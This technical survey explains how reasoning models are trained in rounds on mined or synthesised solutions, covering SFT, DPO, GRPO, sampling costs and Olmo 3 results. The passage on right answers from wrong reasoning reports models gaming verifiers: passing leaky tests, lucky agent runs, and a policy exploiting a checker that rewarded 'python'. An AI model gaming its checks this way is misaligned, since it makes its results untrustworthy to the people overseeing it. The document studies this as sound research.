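# Synthesised Preference Data or a Model's Own Samples in the Iterative Alignment of Reasoning Models

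## What are the two sources of training examples, and where do they enter the training loop?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives a final answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a standard example. Its developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, with rewards for a correct answer and a correct format. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the model's responses grew longer during training, and that phrases like "wait" often mark where it goes back over earlier steps. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found such passages in the pretrained model's output before any reinforcement learning.

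Developers improve reasoning models in rounds. In each round, they collect better and worse solutions to a set of problems, update the model to make the better ones more probable, and start the next round from the updated model. The better solutions can come from two sources. *Mining* takes them from the model's own output, by sampling many attempts and keeping the good ones. *Synthesis* produces them with outside help. Either a stronger model writes the solution, or the model itself writes it after seeing a hint, the answer or part of a solution (*guided self-generation*). Developers use the same method for safety training, where the better response is a well-judged refusal or a careful answer.

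In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the model under training is the *policy*, a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. It produces a response one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the probability of a whole response is a product:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A *trace* is one full response, including both the working and the answer; many papers call it a trajectory or rollout. Because the policy samples each token from its own probabilities, the same prompt can yield a different trace every time. As a hypothetical example, a middling model asked for the remainder when $7^{100}$ is divided by 13 might reach the correct answer, 9, in two out of eight attempts.

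### The loop

A *verifier* determines which attempts count as good. In mathematics, it can be a few lines of code that compare the final answer with a stored one. In programming, it runs the code, because a correct program may look nothing like the reference solution. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote 164 problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each and counted a program as correct if it passed them. Where no program can check the result, another language model judges it. *Cowork-Gym* (2026), which trains agents for office-style work, scores each trace with both kinds of verifier. The *acceptance rate* is the share of the policy's samples on a prompt that the verifier accepts, which is 25% in the example above.

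In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) ran the loop starting from Llama-2-70B-Chat, using about 7,500 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. For each problem they sampled 30 solutions, checked only the final answers, and matched right solutions with wrong ones to make ten pairs. They updated the model on the resulting 55,000 to 60,000 pairs, then sampled again from the updated model, repeating the process for four rounds in all. Accuracy on unseen problems rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after the first round, then to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%.

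Much of the gain after the first round came from fresh samples rather than more samples. When Pang and colleagues doubled the number of pairs in a single round, accuracy reached 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after two rounds. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reports a similar result. Early in training, fine-tuning on correct samples from the initial model worked about as well as fine-tuning on samples from the current model, but the second method pulled clearly ahead once the two models had diverged. For this reason, the literature distinguishes *on-policy* data, which the current policy has just written, from *off-policy* data, which is everything else, including text from an older version of the same model.

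Mining and synthesis differ at the sampling step, and the later steps of checking, pairing and updating can stay the same. A mining loop can also include outside data. Pang and colleagues added the dataset's human-written solution to the winners so that a problem would not drop out if all 30 of the model's samples failed.

### Three ways to update the policy

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) raises the probability of a given trace token by token. Its loss is $-\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, averaged over the tokens. Suppose the trace contains "the remainders repeat every 12" and the policy gives "12" a probability of 0.25. The loss on that token is 1.39. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. The loss has no term for bad traces, so their probability can rise too. When Pang and colleagues trained only on correct solutions, the probability of wrong solutions rose nearly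 as much as that of correct ones. SFT on those correct solutions reached 65.2% accuracy, compared with 73.1% after one round of training with pairs.

The other two methods need a way to say how far one distribution lies from another. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_z p(z) \log \frac{p(z)}{q(z)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the distributions agree, and it is not symmetric. Suppose a stronger model solves the remainder problem half the time by listing remainders until they repeat and half the time by citing a theorem, while the policy lists remainders in 90% of its attempts and cites the theorem in 10%. Then $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{stronger} \,\|\, \text{policy})$ is 0.51 and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{stronger})$ is 0.37. If the policy instead cites the theorem once in a thousand attempts, the first number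 rises to 2.76 but the second only to 0.69. The first direction averages over what the stronger model writes, so it is large when the policy almost never writes something the stronger model often does. SFT on a stronger model's text minimises that direction, as Lambert derives in *Lecture 7*, while sampling from the policy leads naturally to the other. KL is one way to measure *distribution shift*, the distance between the traces in the training data and those the policy would write unaided.

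*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains on pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a standard goal, to earn as much reward as possible while paying a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL from a fixed *reference model*, and showed that a simple loss on pairs reaches the same optimum. With $y^+$ for the chosen response and $y^-$ for the rejected one:

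$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The reference model is a frozen copy, usually of the policy as it stood when the round began, and the loss depends only on how the policy has changed relative to it. Suppose the chosen trace ends in 9 and the rejected one in 8. At the start the policy and reference agree, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. After some training, the chosen trace is about 150 times as probable as under the reference and the rejected one about 150 times less probable, which is a small change per token over hundreds of tokens. The bracket is now 10. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Pang and colleagues used on GSM8K,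 the loss is 0.31 and the pair still changes the policy. With $\beta = 1$, the loss is almost zero and the pair has little further effect. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference.

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' probabilities, so both can fall as long as the rejected one falls faster. Pang and colleagues saw the chosen solutions become less probable during training and added an SFT term on them to counter this. On the same first-round pairs, plain DPO reached 61.8%, and DPO with the extra term reached 73.1%.

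Rafailov and colleagues wrote their formula for pairs that human labellers rank by taste. The GSM8K loop applies the same formula to pairs in which a correct solution is ranked above an incorrect one. The term *preference data* covers both kinds of pair.

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does not use pairs. It samples a group of traces on one prompt, scores each, and compares each score with the group's average. If correct traces score 1 and wrong ones 0, and two of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so a correct trace gets an *advantage* of +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. The update raises or lowers the probability of every token in a trace according to its advantage. The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the advantages to +1.73 and −0.58. Liu and colleagues dropped the division because it gives extra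 weight to problems that the policy nearly always or almost never solves. In both versions, if all eight traces fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem. The number of samples needed to avoid this depends on the acceptance rate.

A related number describes what lies within the policy's reach. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts is correct. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing $n$ samples, counting the $c$ correct ones, and computing

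$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and then averaging over problems. For two correct samples out of eight, pass@4 comes to 0.79. The obvious shortcut, $1 - 0.75^4$, gives 0.68, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of the programming problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. Mining draws on the difference between those two figures.

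### Where the loop came from

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a six-billion-parameter model write reasoning for questions, kept the reasoning that led to the right answer, fine-tuned the model on it and repeated the process. The loop stalled on questions the model could not solve, so for those they showed it the answer, had it write reasoning towards that answer, and deleted the hint before training. The model reached 72.5% on a test of everyday knowledge, compared with 73.0% for a model thirty times its size. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, simplified the method and called it rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They sampled 100 solutions per problem, discarded the wrong ones, kept one for each distinct list of equations, and fine-tuned on those. This raised the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA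 from 35.9% to 41.7% on GSM8K, and pooling correct solutions from several models raised it to 49.3%. The 2024 loop of Pang and colleagues also used the wrong solutions, as material for DPO. All three methods are usually cited as self-improvement, but each uses some text or hints from outside the model. Current pipelines mix sources openly. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), for instance, describes SFT on synthetic and human-written data, then a stage in which a teacher model scores the student's own traces, then reinforcement learning.

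### Who writes, and who judges

A method's name doesn't reliably show where its data came from. *Rejection fine-tuning*, for example, covers both mining and synthesis. Yuan and colleagues began with samples from a fine-tuned version of the same model, while *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) has a teacher such as GPT-4 write the solutions. Lambert points out that "distillation" also has two meanings: matching a teacher's full probability distribution and, in everyday use, training on a stronger model's output. His definition of synthetic data includes traces that another model has only labelled.

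Separating who wrote a trace from who judged it clears up most of the confusion about where training examples come from. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) separates the source of the "states" (the half-finished texts at which the model learns what comes next) from the source of the training signal. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the whole field first by who produced the trace, then by the form of supervision.

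Separating the source of the responses from the source of the grades matters most when reading experiments. A team that compares GPT-4's solutions, graded by GPT-4, with a model's own solutions, graded by an answer checker, has changed both the source and the grader. Better designs change only one of them. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) took response pairs from an existing public dataset and re-ranked them with the same preference model that ranked the policy's own samples, so the main difference was where the responses came from. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) fixes the teacher and the loss and varies only whether the teacher or the student generates the trace.

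### One problem, five sources

We can order the common sources of training examples by how much of each example comes from outside the policy.

| Source | Who writes | What comes from outside | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided samples | The policy | A right-or-wrong mark | Verifier |
| Samples under a hint | The policy, with the hint in view | The hint and the mark | Verifier |
| Samples graded by a teacher | The policy | A target for every token | The teacher |
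| Traces by a stronger model | The stronger model | The whole positive trace | Usually a verifier |
| Pairs by two other models | Two other models | Both traces | Verifier or preference model |

This is not quite an ordering by distribution shift. Teacher-graded samples stand third, yet their text is exactly what the policy writes unaided.

For **unaided samples**, the prompt is the remainder problem alone. Six of the eight attempts fail, for example because they assume that the remainders of successive powers of 7 repeat every 13 steps, which leads to $7^9$ and the answer 8. Two succeed by listing the remainders: 7, 10, 5, 9, 11, 12, 6, 3, 8, 4, 2, 1, and then 7 again. The cycle has length 12 and $100 = 8 \times 12 + 4$, so the answer is the fourth remainder, 9. For SFT, the training example is the prompt followed by one of these two successful traces. DPO adds a failed trace as the rejected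 response, and GRPO uses all eight traces.

**Under a hint**, the prompt has an extra line during sampling, such as "the answer is 9" or "$7^{12}$ leaves remainder 1". The policy still writes in its own style, but may now skip the list and split 100 into eight twelves and four. Developers then delete the extra line, so the training example reads as if the policy had solved the problem without it. The hint is *privileged information*, which is available during training but not in use. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO*, show the policy the final answer and use the resulting explanation as the positive example for DPO or GRPO. An answer checker is a weak filter here because the policy can copy the 9 to the end of bad working.

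**A teacher's grades** can make a failed trace useful for training, so no attempt has to succeed. Where the policy wrote that the remainders repeat every 13 steps, a teacher given the same text up to that point might put 95% of its probability on "12". The training example is the policy's trace together with the teacher's probabilities at each position. This method is called *on-policy distillation*, which *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) defines as teacher guidance on traces that the student generates. If the teacher is the same model given a hint, the method is *self-distillation*.

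**A stronger model's trace** might read, "By Fermat's little theorem, $7^{12} \equiv 1 \pmod{13}$. Since $100 = 8 \times 12 + 4$, $7^{100} \equiv 7^4 \equiv 9$." The trace is short and correct, and any answer checker will pass it, but the policy takes this route once in a thousand attempts. The training example pairs the bare problem with this trace, and every token of the trace counts equally in the loss.

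**Pairs by two other models** contain nothing written by the policy. The chosen response is the Fermat solution. The rejected one, from a third model, misreads the power as a product, computes $7 \times 100 = 700$ and answers 11. The policy might never make that mistake, in which case DPO would be lowering a probability that was already close to zero. Outside pairs can be closer to the policy's own errors. In *LegalDrill* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a single stronger model writes both responses to legal questions, but an auditing model first examines the small student's own attempts and records the kinds of error in them. The stronger model then writes the rejected response around one of those errors. In the remainder problem, that response would be a trace written by the stronger model that assumes a cycle of 13.

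## How many samples does it take to find a good one?

The only external input mining requires is a judgement of each trace, so its main overhead is the failed traces the policy generates before it produces a good one.

### The loop in practice

Qin, Liu and Liu (2025), in *DIVE*, ran a typical mining loop on a 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral-7B. They used GSM8K and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Each round went as follows:

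1. Draw $k$ traces per problem from the current policy. Some runs used $k = 10$ and others $k = 50$.
2. Compare each final answer with the stored one, and sort the traces into a correct pool and an incorrect pool.
3. Thin out near-duplicates. The plain version of the loop skipped this step, and an improved version repeatedly picked the trace most unlike those already chosen.
4. Match correct traces with incorrect ones to make up to five pairs per problem, and skip any problem with an empty pool.
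5. Update the policy with DPO plus an SFT term, then draw again from the new policy.

In the plain version, over at most six rounds, drawing 50 traces instead of 10 raised the best accuracy from 70.4% to 71.8% on GSM8K and from 17.6% to 18.6% on MATH. The cap on pairs probably helps explain these small gains, since extra traces add pairs only for problems where ten traces gave fewer than five pairs.

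Other versions of the loop differ mainly in which samples they keep. Keeping every correct trace for SFT skews the data towards easy problems. Out of 32 draws, a problem with an acceptance rate of 0.9 yields about 29 correct traces, while a problem with a rate of 0.03 yields about one. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, limited this skew by drawing 100 traces per problem and keeping at most four correct, distinct ones. Keeping a single pair per problem gives every problem equal weight but discards most of the samples.

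Pairing the best trace with the worst requires a graded score, because marking each trace only right or wrong leaves most of them tied. In programming, the score can be the share of unit tests passed. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) tried that share as a reward when training their open reasoning models.

GRPO effectively mines the model's own samples continuously. After each update on a few hundred problems, it discards the traces and draws the next batch from the slightly changed policy.

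### What one success costs

Let $p$ be the acceptance rate on a problem, and let $E$ be the average number of draws needed to get the first success. We make one draw, and with probability $1-p$ it fails and the search starts again. So $E = 1 + (1-p)E$, which gives $E = 1/p$.

All $k$ draws fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$. Pairs and GRPO also need at least one failure, and all $k$ draws succeed with probability $p^k$. The chance of a group with both outcomes is therefore

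$$1-(1-p)^k-p^k.$$

With traces of 16,000 tokens, the costs are:

| Acceptance rate $p$ | Draws per success | Tokens per success | Mixed group, $k=8$ | Mixed group, $k=32$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 53,000 | 94.2% | 99.999% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.6 million | 7.7% | 27.5% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 160 million | 0.08% | 0.32% |

In these rows $p^k$ is too small to show, so the last two columns also give the chance of at least one success. It matters for easy problems, since at $p = 0.9$ a group of eight is entirely correct 43% of the time.

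For small $p$, the chance of a success is close to $kp$. Quadrupling the group size roughly quadruples both the compute and this chance, so large groups do not reduce the compute needed per rare success. Finding a success can also take many more draws than the average. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Knapsack RL*, calculate that at $p = 0.01$ a 90% chance of a mixed group takes 229 draws.

Sixteen thousand tokens is a realistic length. Ettinger and colleagues report a mean of 14,628 with a limit of about 32,000, and estimate that generating traces took about 5 times as much computing as training on them for their 32-billion-parameter model and 14 times as much for their 7-billion-parameter model. The table may underestimate token use on hard problems, since nearly every attempt at them fails and *InT* (2026) cites findings that failed attempts run 10,000 to 15,000 tokens longer than successful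 ones.

### Groups without a gradient

When every trace in a group fails, each one scores exactly the group's average, so GRPO gets no learning signal from the group, even though the traces may contain many different errors. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) examines one such group of eight, for which the GRPO gradient was exactly zero. Four traces ran out of tokens without calling the code interpreter, a fifth ended after one failed call, and the other three settled on an algorithm with the same kind of flaw.

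Groups in which every trace fails or every trace succeeds are common. Li and colleagues tracked Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 18,000 mathematics problems, with eight traces per problem. The share of groups in which all eight traces failed peaked near 95% early in training and was still around 20% late in training, by which time groups in which all eight succeeded had become common. The share of traces that contributed to the update never exceeded 60%. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) found that 43% of the recorded GRPO gradients were zero for a 4-billion-parameter model and 49% for an 8-billion-parameter model.

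The usual remedy is *dynamic sampling*, which comes from DAPO (2025). It generates traces for more problems than the batch needs, discards problems whose traces all have the same outcome, and trains on the rest. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to write database queries, draws 12 times as many problems as it needs, with 16 traces each. Ettinger and colleagues instead kept sampling until the batch was full, and found that this made training more stable.

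Dynamic sampling keeps the batch full and avoids using training computation on useless groups, but those groups must still be generated. If a share $\Phi$ of groups is mixed, a batch of $B$ mixed groups requires about $Bk/\Phi$ traces. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (Nomand, Voss and colleagues, 2026) reports a small single-GPU study that used 630,000 traces with dynamic sampling and 150,000 without it. The extra sampling raised average accuracy from 46.5% to 54.0%.

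This helps little with the hardest problems. With groups of eight, a problem at $p = 0.0001$ passes the filter about once in 1,250 visits. Some pipelines remove such problems from the training set altogether. Li and colleagues object that this removes the problems where turning a failure into a success would teach the model the most.

### How many problems are that hard?

For a single problem, the chance of still having no success shrinks exponentially with $k$. Averaged over a whole benchmark, it often shrinks much more slowly, as a power of $k$. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that this can happen only if enough of the problems have success rates close to zero. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the resulting law as

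$$1-\text{pass@}k \approx C\,k^{-\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ depends on how thickly the problems crowd towards $p = 0$. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, halving the unsolved share would take four times as many samples, and halving it again another four times. New problems keep yielding, but each batch of them costs more than the last.

It is hard to tell during training which problems these are. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) points out that with $n$ samples any success rate below $1/n$ tends to look like zero, and its measurements used at least 16,384 samples per problem. Eight samples are far too few, because at $p = 0.01$ all eight fail 92% of the time. That makes such a problem nearly indistinguishable from one at $p = 0.0001$, which needs a hundred times as many samples on average to produce a correct one.

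### Where to spend the draws

Very large groups can lower accuracy on hard problems, although the arithmetic suggests using large groups for them. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *IsoCompute Playbook*, using about 120,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips to compare ways of dividing fixed computing budgets between traces per problem (the group size), problems per batch and number of updates. On problems that the starting model solved 30% to 60% of the time, the best group size rose with the budget and levelled off at 512. On problems it solved at most 6% of the time, the best size levelled off earlier, and groups of 512 ended with lower accuracy.

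Their explanation is that, at a fixed budget, larger groups mean fewer updates. Many of the hard problems produce no correct answer even in 512 draws (at $p = 0.0001$ per draw, the chance of at least one success is 5%), while smaller groups allow repeated updates on the problems the model can sometimes solve. The best group size also depends on the goal. On hard problems, larger groups increased the number solved at least once in four attempts, whereas on easy problems they mainly increased the number solved in all four.

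A second approach varies the group size by problem. Li and colleagues estimate each problem's $p$ from the previous pass through the data. They score each possible group size by multiplying the chance of a mixed group by $p(1-p)^2$, an approximation of how much one update would raise $p$, and choose the sizes with the highest total score across problems. Some problems received up to 93 traces while the average stayed at eight, and average accuracy across benchmarks rose by roughly 2 to 4 points over uniform GRPO. Uniform allocation needed about twice as much compute to reach the same accuracy.

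The effect on the hardest problems was modest. The number of problems with no successes at the end of training fell from 3,793 to 3,596. The scoring rule partly explains this, because $p(1-p)^2$ peaks at $p = 1/3$ and is about 15 times smaller at $p = 0.01$. Problems with an estimated $p$ of zero get only leftover samples. Still, 577 of the 3,596 had at least one success earlier in training.

Published allocation rules differ on how many samples hard problems should get. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives hard problems more traces while keeping the average per problem fixed, and *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) also argues that very hard problems may need more. *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives fewer to problems that repeatedly return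 uniform groups. Each policy makes sense at different values of $p$. Ninety-three draws find at least one success 99% of the time at $p = 0.05$ and 61% of the time at 0.01, but less than 1% of the time at 0.0001. Reallocation can extend mining to problems about ten times harder. Beyond that, $p$ itself has to rise, through either progress on other problems or a hint.

### What the failures are worth

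At $p = 0.01$ the policy writes an average of 99 failed traces for each success, and SFT discards the failures. Setlur and colleagues showed in 2024 how much this could waste. They had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new mathematics problems with solutions, fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on them, then sampled from those models. Adding the models' own correct traces improved performance about as much as doubling the synthetic data. Adding failed traces through standard DPO brought little further improvement as the data grew.

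The failures became useful when the team found the first step in each one from which the model's own continuations could be expected to end in a wrong answer, and trained against the trace up to that point. In the remainder problem from the previous section, that step is the claim that the remainders repeat every 13 steps, and the correct arithmetic around it is not blamed. With this method, the models performed as well as they would have with eight times as much synthetic data and only correct traces. Part of the benefit came from unlearning irrelevant or wrong steps in traces that had still reached the right answer.

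Later work used negative samples in reinforcement learning. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) is the usual reference, and *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) cites it for the argument that learning from negative samples generalises better. Lowering the probability of a wrong token raises the probability of the alternatives. Suppose the policy continues "the remainders repeat every" with the wrong number "13" at probability 0.6, the correct number "12" at 0.3 and other numbers at 0.1. If training lowers "13" to 0.4 and the other numbers gain in proportion, "12" rises to 0.45 without the policy seeing a correct trace. If "12" had started at 0.001, it would rise only to 0.0015. Negative samples therefore help most where the right continuation is already fairly likely.

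This limits what they can do for groups in which every trace fails. *Know What You Know* (2026) gives each trace in such a group an advantage of −1, so the gradient is no longer zero. The update makes those traces less likely, but nothing indicates which traces should become more likely. *InT* raises the same objection to negative advantages in general, and adds that failed traces often begin with a long run of correct steps, which the penalty also makes less likely. *ResRL* (2026) tries to protect whatever wrong traces share with right ones by excluding it from the penalty.

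*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that models learn considerably more from near misses than from random wrong answers, and trains a separate model to write plausible wrong answers. Mining yields some near misses without a separate model, since it collects the policy's own mistakes.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

One mistake an answer checker can make is to reject a correct answer, for instance because of unusual formatting. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that rule-based checkers in mathematics miss 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. This is a minor problem, since it raises the number of samples needed to find a correct answer that the checker accepts by at most 16%.

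The other error is a *false positive*, a trace that reaches the correct answer through invalid reasoning. It is worse for mining because it puts bad traces into the training set. In the remainder problem, a policy that guesses among the numbers 1 to 12 will be right one time in twelve. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a 32-billion-parameter model to inspect correct traces from three models and judged 20% to 40% of them flawed. Automatic judges can be too strict, but human annotators in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also found skipped steps, unjustified assumptions, calculation slips and misread concepts behind correct answers.

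The share of false positives can rise steeply as problems get harder. Let $s$ be the chance that the policy solves a problem soundly, and $g$ the chance that any other attempt lands on the right answer anyway. The checker accepts a share $p = s + (1-s)g$ of the traces, and the flawed share of those is

$$\frac{(1-s)\,g}{s+(1-s)\,g}.$$

With $g = 0.01$, flawed traces make up 2% of the accepted ones at $s = 0.3$, half at $s = 0.01$ and 99% at $s = 0.0001$. At $s = 0.0001$, the measured acceptance rate is about 0.01, so the problem looks a hundred times easier than it is. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) derives the same relation for multiple-choice tests, where $g$ is 0.25 with four options. Because $g$ is far smaller when the answer is a long algebraic expression, the risk of accepting flawed traces is greatest on problems with guessable answers.

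The measurements mostly fit the simple model. Wang and colleagues found more false positives on harder benchmarks, and found that they affect pass@k more than they affect methods that select one answer with a scoring model, because a single fluke among many attempts counts as a solution. Ding and colleagues found the highest share of flawed traces on problems where the policy was least accurate. Contrary to the simple model, however, the flawed share stayed near 30% when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, even though its accuracy rose steadily. They attribute this to training that rewards flawed and sound traces equally, so both become more common. Penalising flawed traces improved the final results but slowed progress at the start, when lucky shortcuts apparently still help.

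Coding agents can also pass tests by luck. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) scored 1,136 coding-agent runs that had passed their tests and classed 10.7% as lucky, meaning that the agent succeeded through blind retries, by breaking and re-fixing things, or without checking its work. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% depending on the model.

Weak tests can also pass wrong programs, and resampling can't fix that. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites earlier work showing that such errors limit what sampling until a program passes can achieve. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that test accuracy dropped suddenly partway through training when problems with weak tests were mixed in. But Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment in which leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8 points and left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged. They conclude that the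 error rate matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger the error. In one controlled test, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the checker wrongly rewarded responses containing "python".

Stricter checking removes traces that reach the right answer by luck, but it also means more samples are needed to find a good one. *ContextRL* (2026), which trains models on images and text, used a better-informed judge to re-examine about 230,000 traces. It found that 8.9% had the right answer but mistaken reasoning, which is roughly 15% of the traces with the right answer. Rejecting these leaves more groups with no correct trace.

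## Does a stronger model write better training examples?

When the policy almost never solves a problem, a developer can have a stronger teacher model write the solution instead. This replaces thousands of failed samples with one or two traces. The developer then has to decide which teacher to use, because the highest-scoring one often produces worse students than a weaker one.

### From prompts to traces

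Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, tested each step of the synthesis pipeline in more than 1,000 experiments. In each one they built a dataset of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on it, and compared scores on mathematics, code and science.

The first step is to choose prompts. Student models trained on questions from the best of the 27 programming sources scored 17 points higher on average than those trained on questions from the worst. Taking questions from only the best two sources worked better than taking the same number from sixteen. In code and mathematics, keeping the questions that another model rated hardest, or gave the longest answers to, added a further 4 to 6 points over random selection.

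The teacher model then writes the traces. Sampling 16 answers to each question worked about as well as collecting more questions, so extra answers can make up for a shortage of good questions.

The third step, filtering out bad answers, did not help. The team used various methods to select half of 63,200 mathematics answers. Students trained on a random half averaged 64.8% on mathematics, against 61.4% for a half chosen after verification by a GPT model. With an earlier version of the dataset, verification lowered the average of a 7-billion-parameter student from 45.0% to 41.9% but raised that of a 32-billion-parameter student from 62.1% to 64.5%. One possible reason is that filtering removes the hardest problems first, since the teacher gets those wrong.

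The 7-billion-parameter model trained on the final set of 1.2 million examples scored 53% on AIME 2025, a hard school mathematics competition. The model of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 38%.

A developer can train on the teacher's traces either as SFT targets or as the chosen responses in preference pairs. Olmo 3 Think allows a direct comparison of the two.

### The same traces, used in two ways

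In December 2025, the Allen Institute for AI published a full description of Olmo 3 Think, a pair of open reasoning models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ettinger and colleagues began with SFT on about 2.3 million examples. The open model QwQ-32B wrote most of the mathematics and code traces, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the chat and safety traces. The team regenerated traces that had hit the length limit, ran many of the programs against tests, and removed traces that were repetitive or mentioned other developers.

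For the next stage they built preference pairs on 200,000 prompts, only about a tenth of which were mathematical. Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen trace, and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. They assumed that the larger model's trace was better, without using a verifier to compare the two. They also left the rejected traces unfiltered, because a wrong trace might increase the contrast with the chosen one.

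They then took a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model and trained it either by SFT on the chosen traces alone or by DPO on the pairs:

| Model | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench (code) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, source of chosen traces | 83.2 | 71.0 | 80.3 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, source of rejected traces | 35.1 | 15.2 | 11.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
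| Olmo 7B before this stage | 70.3 | 58.8 | 71.0 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| After SFT on chosen traces | 64.5 | 52.8 | 61.0 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| After DPO on pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 75.7 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Training Olmo to imitate a model that scored 13 points higher lowered its scores on all ten benchmarks. Using DPO to train it on the same good traces paired with bad ones raised its score by 7.5 points on AIME 2025 and 5.6 on LiveCodeBench. DPO also lowered its score by 4.5 points on IFEval and by about a point or less on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

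Ettinger and colleagues suggest that SFT failed because Qwen3-32B's traces were weaker than those Olmo had already learned from. The experiment does not distinguish this explanation from distribution shift, since the new traces also came from a different model.

The final 7-billion-parameter model went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning. These scores are averages of three runs:

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
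|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 |
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |

The fall on MATH after DPO is probably real, since scores on that benchmark typically vary by only about 0.25 points between runs. The 32-billion-parameter model had no such fall.

DPO also gave reinforcement learning a better starting point. In a separate comparison, 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning raised the SFT model's average from 70.1 to 71.9 and the DPO model's from 72.7 to 74.1. DPO alone did slightly better than reinforcement learning alone. On AIME 2025, reinforcement learning cut DPO's lead from 5.1 points to 1.8. These are single runs, so small differences mean little. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the DPO model also solved more AIME problems when allowed up to 32 attempts, which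 gives reinforcement learning more successful attempts to learn from.

Neither comparison includes pairs mined from Olmo's own samples. The results show that training on preference pairs built from these synthesised traces worked better than imitating the traces, but they don't show whether mined pairs would have worked as well.

### Learning from the gap between two responses

The recipe for Olmo's pairs came from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes that a pair of responses can improve a model even when neither is better than what the model already writes, as long as one is better than the other. This claim is stronger than any the Olmo experiment tests.

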